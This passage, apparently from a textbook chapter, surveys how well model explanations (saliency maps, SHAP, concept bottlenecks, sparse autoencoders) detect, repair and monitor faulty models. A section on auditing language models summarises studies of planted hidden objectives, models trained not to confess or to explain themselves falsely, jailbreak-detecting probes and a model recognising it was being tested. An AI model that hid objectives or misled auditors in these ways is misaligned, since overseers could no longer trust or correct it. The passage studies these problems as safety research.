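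They then tested four methods of making saliency maps. All four start from the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each pixel changes. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the average similarity for images with a tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on the tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores the tag | Dogs, model relies on the tag | Dogs, model ignores the tag |
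|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map highlighted the tag slightly more strongly for the model that ignored it. A user who trusted these maps could reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

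If the user doesn't suspect the tag and inspects only images without one, the map has no tag to highlight. The maps from the faulty and sound models did differ for untagged hand X-rays, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. But an engineer with one model has no sound copy to compare it with, and she couldn't tell from a difference between two maps that a hospital tag was the cause.

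The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but its results for the faulty and sound models looked alike when they supplied only medical concepts.

Adebayo and colleagues identified faulty models with a behavioural test. They took images that a model had placed in other classes, added the tag, and counted how often the answer changed to the class that went with the tag. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every planted feature. Once someone suspects the tag, this test is quicker to interpret than any of the maps. The study did not compare the two for users who suspect nothing.

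*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a score that can compare all types of explanation on unknown spurious features, and argues that some types may be effective. But even if an explanation contains enough information to distinguish faulty models from sound ones, a person still has to recognise what that information means.

### What feature attributions cannot establish

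A person who knows which feature to check can still misread its attribution. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare a case with a baseline, such as the training data or a black image. Both are complete, meaning that a case's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output for the baseline. They are also linear. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

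Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these two properties prevent a method from reliably revealing how a flexible model behaves near a given case. A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the case be 1. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does in between. Suppose three models follow straight lines between these outputs and continue in the same direction beyond 1:

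| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |

Models A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to an increase in the feature. If the feature were income and the output the chance of getting a loan, an applicant could not tell from the attribution whether earning more would help. Model C has an attribution of zero even though its output depends heavily on the feature.

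The theorem concerns a user who must use only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether it uses a watermark. In the worst case, the user's rate of correct detections is no higher than the rate of false alarms, which is no better than guessing. Trained models might avoid this worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show in which direction to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they are weaker evidence about methods that score larger patches.

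This study does compare attribution with behavioural testing, at least in theory. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than L per unit of a feature. A change of size ε in the output then can't be narrower than about 2ε/L, because the output needs room to climb and come back down. If a tester tries n random values in a range of width δ, the chance of detecting such a change is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

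and there are no false alarms. For a change of 1% in the output, a range of 5% and L = 1, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, so five tries detect the change 92% of the time. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 model evaluations for a detection rate above 90%, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. That is less expensive than it sounds. For each SHAP explanation on tabular data, the researchers combined 100 samples of training data with 500 samples of feature subsets, which could require up to 50,000 evaluations.

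Direct testing is therefore the better choice when the user has a precise question about a few features. It quickly becomes impractical for a question about all 46 pneumonia findings at once, and the user must already know which question to ask.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes another difficulty, which arises in ranking features that carry nearly the same information, such as readings from two thermometers in one room. Retraining can shift a model's reliance from one to the other without changing its accuracy. A ranking must then either change with every retraining to match the model or be wrong about some of the models. The solution is to leave such features tied, which means giving up a complete ranking.

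### Repairing a fault

The simplest repair is to delete the features that shouldn't matter. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by whether they are about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the headers of 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. Stripping the headers would not have been enough, because the classifier also used the names of people who posted often.

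The researchers asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to read ten posts with explanations and mark words to delete. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the workers had removed an average of 200 words, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. Testing the first classifier on those pages would have revealed its poor accuracy but would not have produced a list of words to delete. The study had no comparison group that chose words using only the model's errors.

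In images, the misleading part is often harder to delete cleanly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark the parts that should not matter and penalise the model for being sensitive to them:

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [Aₙd × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙd]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary log loss over examples n and classes k, where y is the true answer and ŷ is the predicted probability. In the second term, Aₙd is 1 if someone marked feature d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the predictions would change if that feature changed slightly, so sensitivity to a marked feature raises the loss. The last term penalizes large weights θ.

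They tested it on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square corresponded to the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. A network trained with the squares marked and the penalty applied matched the 96% accuracy that the same kind of network reached on digits without squares.

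A developer can't use held-out images from the same source to choose λ₁, because they contain the same misleading squares. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. On a set of simple coloured images, they changed which rule the network learned by marking only 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, though every training batch had to include some of them.

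The penalty controls only small changes around the training examples, and someone has to know what to mark. Ross and colleagues also tried a version without marks, which trains one model, penalises the next for relying on the same features, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On the digits, the second model already reached normal accuracy. The researchers argue that imprecise marks do less harm with a penalty than with deletion, but they did not compare the two. Anyone who knew where the squares were could also have randomised their shades in the training images.

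Concept bottleneck models build the explanation into the prediction. A first network g predicts concepts that people have named, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and a second network f uses only those concepts to predict the answer:

prediction = f(g(x))

A doctor who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that concept, and the prediction changes accordingly. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models to grade arthritis from ten clinical concepts and to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes. In the version that usually worked best, they trained both networks together to minimise

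loss on the answer + λ × loss on the concepts

| Model | Arthritis grade, typical error (root mean square) | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The network in the last row uses the same labels to learn to predict the concepts as a side task, but it doesn't have to base its answer on them. For birds, this was the most accurate option, nearly four percentage points above the bottleneck. However, people can correct the concepts the bottleneck predicts, and Koh and colleagues report that simulated corrections improved its accuracy substantially.

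A bottleneck model can still predict concepts from irrelevant cues. The first network could use a hospital tag to predict bone spurs, and a doctor reading "bone spur: yes" would not know that it had. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can predict concepts accurately on held-out data by relying on spurious correlations. They also report that bottleneck models can be more robust to covariate shift. They did not compare the cost of labelling concepts with the cost of testing an ordinary network more thoroughly.

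Language models have no ready-made list of concepts, so researchers often look for one with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traces which of these features affect a prediction. In its repair method, SHIFT, a person reviews those features and switches off the ones that are irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that guesses whether someone is a doctor or a nurse partly from their gender. The person would switch off features that respond to words such as "she".

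Marks and colleagues report that SHIFT improved a classifier's performance in new conditions. Anyone who already suspects that the classifier relies on gender could check by swapping the pronouns and seeing whether the answer changes. SHIFT would be more valuable for finding a cue that nobody had thought of, if the autoencoder's dictionary of features contains it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it will. On artificial data with known features, autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. On real models, autoencoders with partly random dictionaries or activity patterns matched fully trained ones on measures of interpretability. A readable list of features may therefore leave out most of what the model uses.

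### Auditing a language model

A language model may have a fault that no list of spurious features would include, such as an aim that it pursues without mentioning it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. This doesn't show that reading the internals made the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data. The researchers could check the teams' answers because they had planted the objective themselves. An ordinary developer whose audit finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the audit missed it.

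At about the same time, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the internal activity of Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion parameters. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. They also added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

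The researchers expected autoencoder features to help under this shift, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features might ignore accidental patterns in the training data. They compared this detector with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the model's activity at one layer.

| Detector | New examples like the training data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
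| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit even the training data | Much worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

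The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find faults in the data by quickly showing that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on them and done worse on new data. But the team thought they could probably have found the differences another way with more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) supports this, since simple methods identified spurious correlations about as well as autoencoders did.

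These experiments compared ways of reading a model's internals, so they don't show whether either beats behavioural testing. They led Smith and colleagues to give less priority to basic research on autoencoders and influenced the team's move towards methods it could check on practical tasks, which their colleague Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One of his examples was work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested, where the simple method of adding a direction to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex ones.

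Two benchmarks from 2026 compare audits with and without access to internals under more controlled conditions. *AuditBench* (2026) gives an AI agent one tool at a time, in addition to its standard abilities, and measures how often it identifies a hidden behaviour in another model that has been trained not to confess. The most successful tools were black-box ones that helped the agent question the model. White-box tools, which read internal activity, helped with some models but, even at their best, did worse than the best black-box tools. For models that had learned the behaviour from artificial documents, the success rate rose from 40.2% with standard abilities to an average of 46.9% across five white-box tools. For models that had learned it from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%.

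An auditor with a white-box tool may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as asking better questions. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by giving white-box and black-box auditors the same record of questions and answers and the same budget, which makes it the closest to a contest between equal teams. It also varies whether the audited model explains its behaviour truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the model explained itself truthfully, black-box questioning matched or beat every white-box method. For models that gave a false explanation or none, *Pando* singles out gradient-based attribution methods.

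*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related pattern in medical language models with planted biases. An auditing agent using only black-box tools was more successful on models that mentioned their bias more often (correlation 0.79). The agent had a limited number of turns, and each use of a white-box tool took two, so reading a model's internals left fewer turns for questions. Black-box tools may therefore look strong in benchmarks partly because the models mention many of the planted faults. Developers most want explanations for faults that a model conceals or can't describe.

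### Watching a deployed model

Explanations can also serve as an alarm after release. A monitor computes the attributions for each new case and compares them with those from the training data. In a linear model with weight wⱼ on feature j and a training average of mⱼ, a standard attribution is

wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ)

If patients become five years older on average and the weight on age is 0.02, the average attribution for age rises by 0.1. If their heart rates rise by ten beats a minute and the weight on heart rate is 0.001, the average attribution for heart rate rises by only 0.01. The monitor would flag age, because the change in age affects the risk score more.

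This can reduce pointless alarms. The monitor of 46 findings described earlier would raise 2.3 false alarms on average, but if the model used only ten of the findings, a monitor of their attributions would raise 0.5. In a linear model, though, attributions are rescaled inputs, so a developer could get the same benefit by monitoring the ten inputs the model uses. For a neural network, attributions may add information about how features combine, but they have the faults that Adebayo and colleagues found. If a hospital started putting tags on its X-rays, attributions could shift towards the tags even though the model ignored them.

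This monitor, like others that lack the true labels, can't detect a change in P(Y | X) if the inputs keep the same distribution. For example, if a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home based on the pneumonia model's predictions, asthma would still have lowered their predicted risk by the same amount while more of them died.

Explanations also can't identify the cause of a shift. If the music-streaming service's records show a fall in listening, the attributions are the same whether people listened less or the software lost their records.

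Monitoring can use a model's internal activity without explaining the model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues expect linear probes to be a way to watch for unsafe behaviour that takes little compute, since theirs were nearly perfect on jailbreaks absent from the training data. A probe only flags a conversation, so somebody still has to read it to find out why it was flagged. Their test held out just two jailbreaks, and attackers will keep inventing others.

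### Do explanations help users?

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge models that identify dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on spurious features and gave the other group no warning. The table gives the median ratings.

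| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model outright, and only when they were given a warning. People who saw only predictions rated the faulty model at least as highly as the sound one, while users of SmoothGrad and TCAV rated it a point lower. Seeing influential training images lowered ratings or left them at 3 for both kinds of model, so the images seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. The study shows that explanations can work better than predictions alone, but it does not show that they work better than testing, because no group could alter a photograph and see whether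 the prediction changed.

People did better when they could compare two models. Ribeiro and colleagues used the newsgroup classifier and a second version trained after removing many misleading words. The second was less accurate on held-out posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). They showed crowd workers six posts, with up to six words highlighted for each model, and asked which model would do better in the real world. Most chose the second, whereas anyone relying on held-out accuracy would have chosen the first. The workers did best when LIME supplied the explanations and the researchers picked posts that covered as many important words as possible.

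A test on the 1,638 web pages would have answered the question more reliably, and the researchers used those pages to establish the right answer. But a developer often has no labelled data from the conditions of use, and here a few explained posts and some general knowledge about religion were a useful substitute. Looking at mistakes alone may not be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people examined many of a classifier's errors on the newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems.

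Explanations can also make people trust a model too much. Ribeiro and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased people's acceptance of film recommendations and other automated advice, but greater acceptance helps only if it is selective. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Without explanations, a user accepts 60 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 70 and 12. The user now accepts ten more right answers and four more wrong ones, so the explanations are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does less than 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, and in a hospital it could easily do more.

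Studies of error detection give little reason to assume that users will be selective. Adebayo and colleagues cite several works suggesting that people struggle to use explanations to find spurious features, including *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. They also describe a large 2021 study of image classification, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, in which attribution maps helped users no more than a much simpler aid, the most similar images from the training data.
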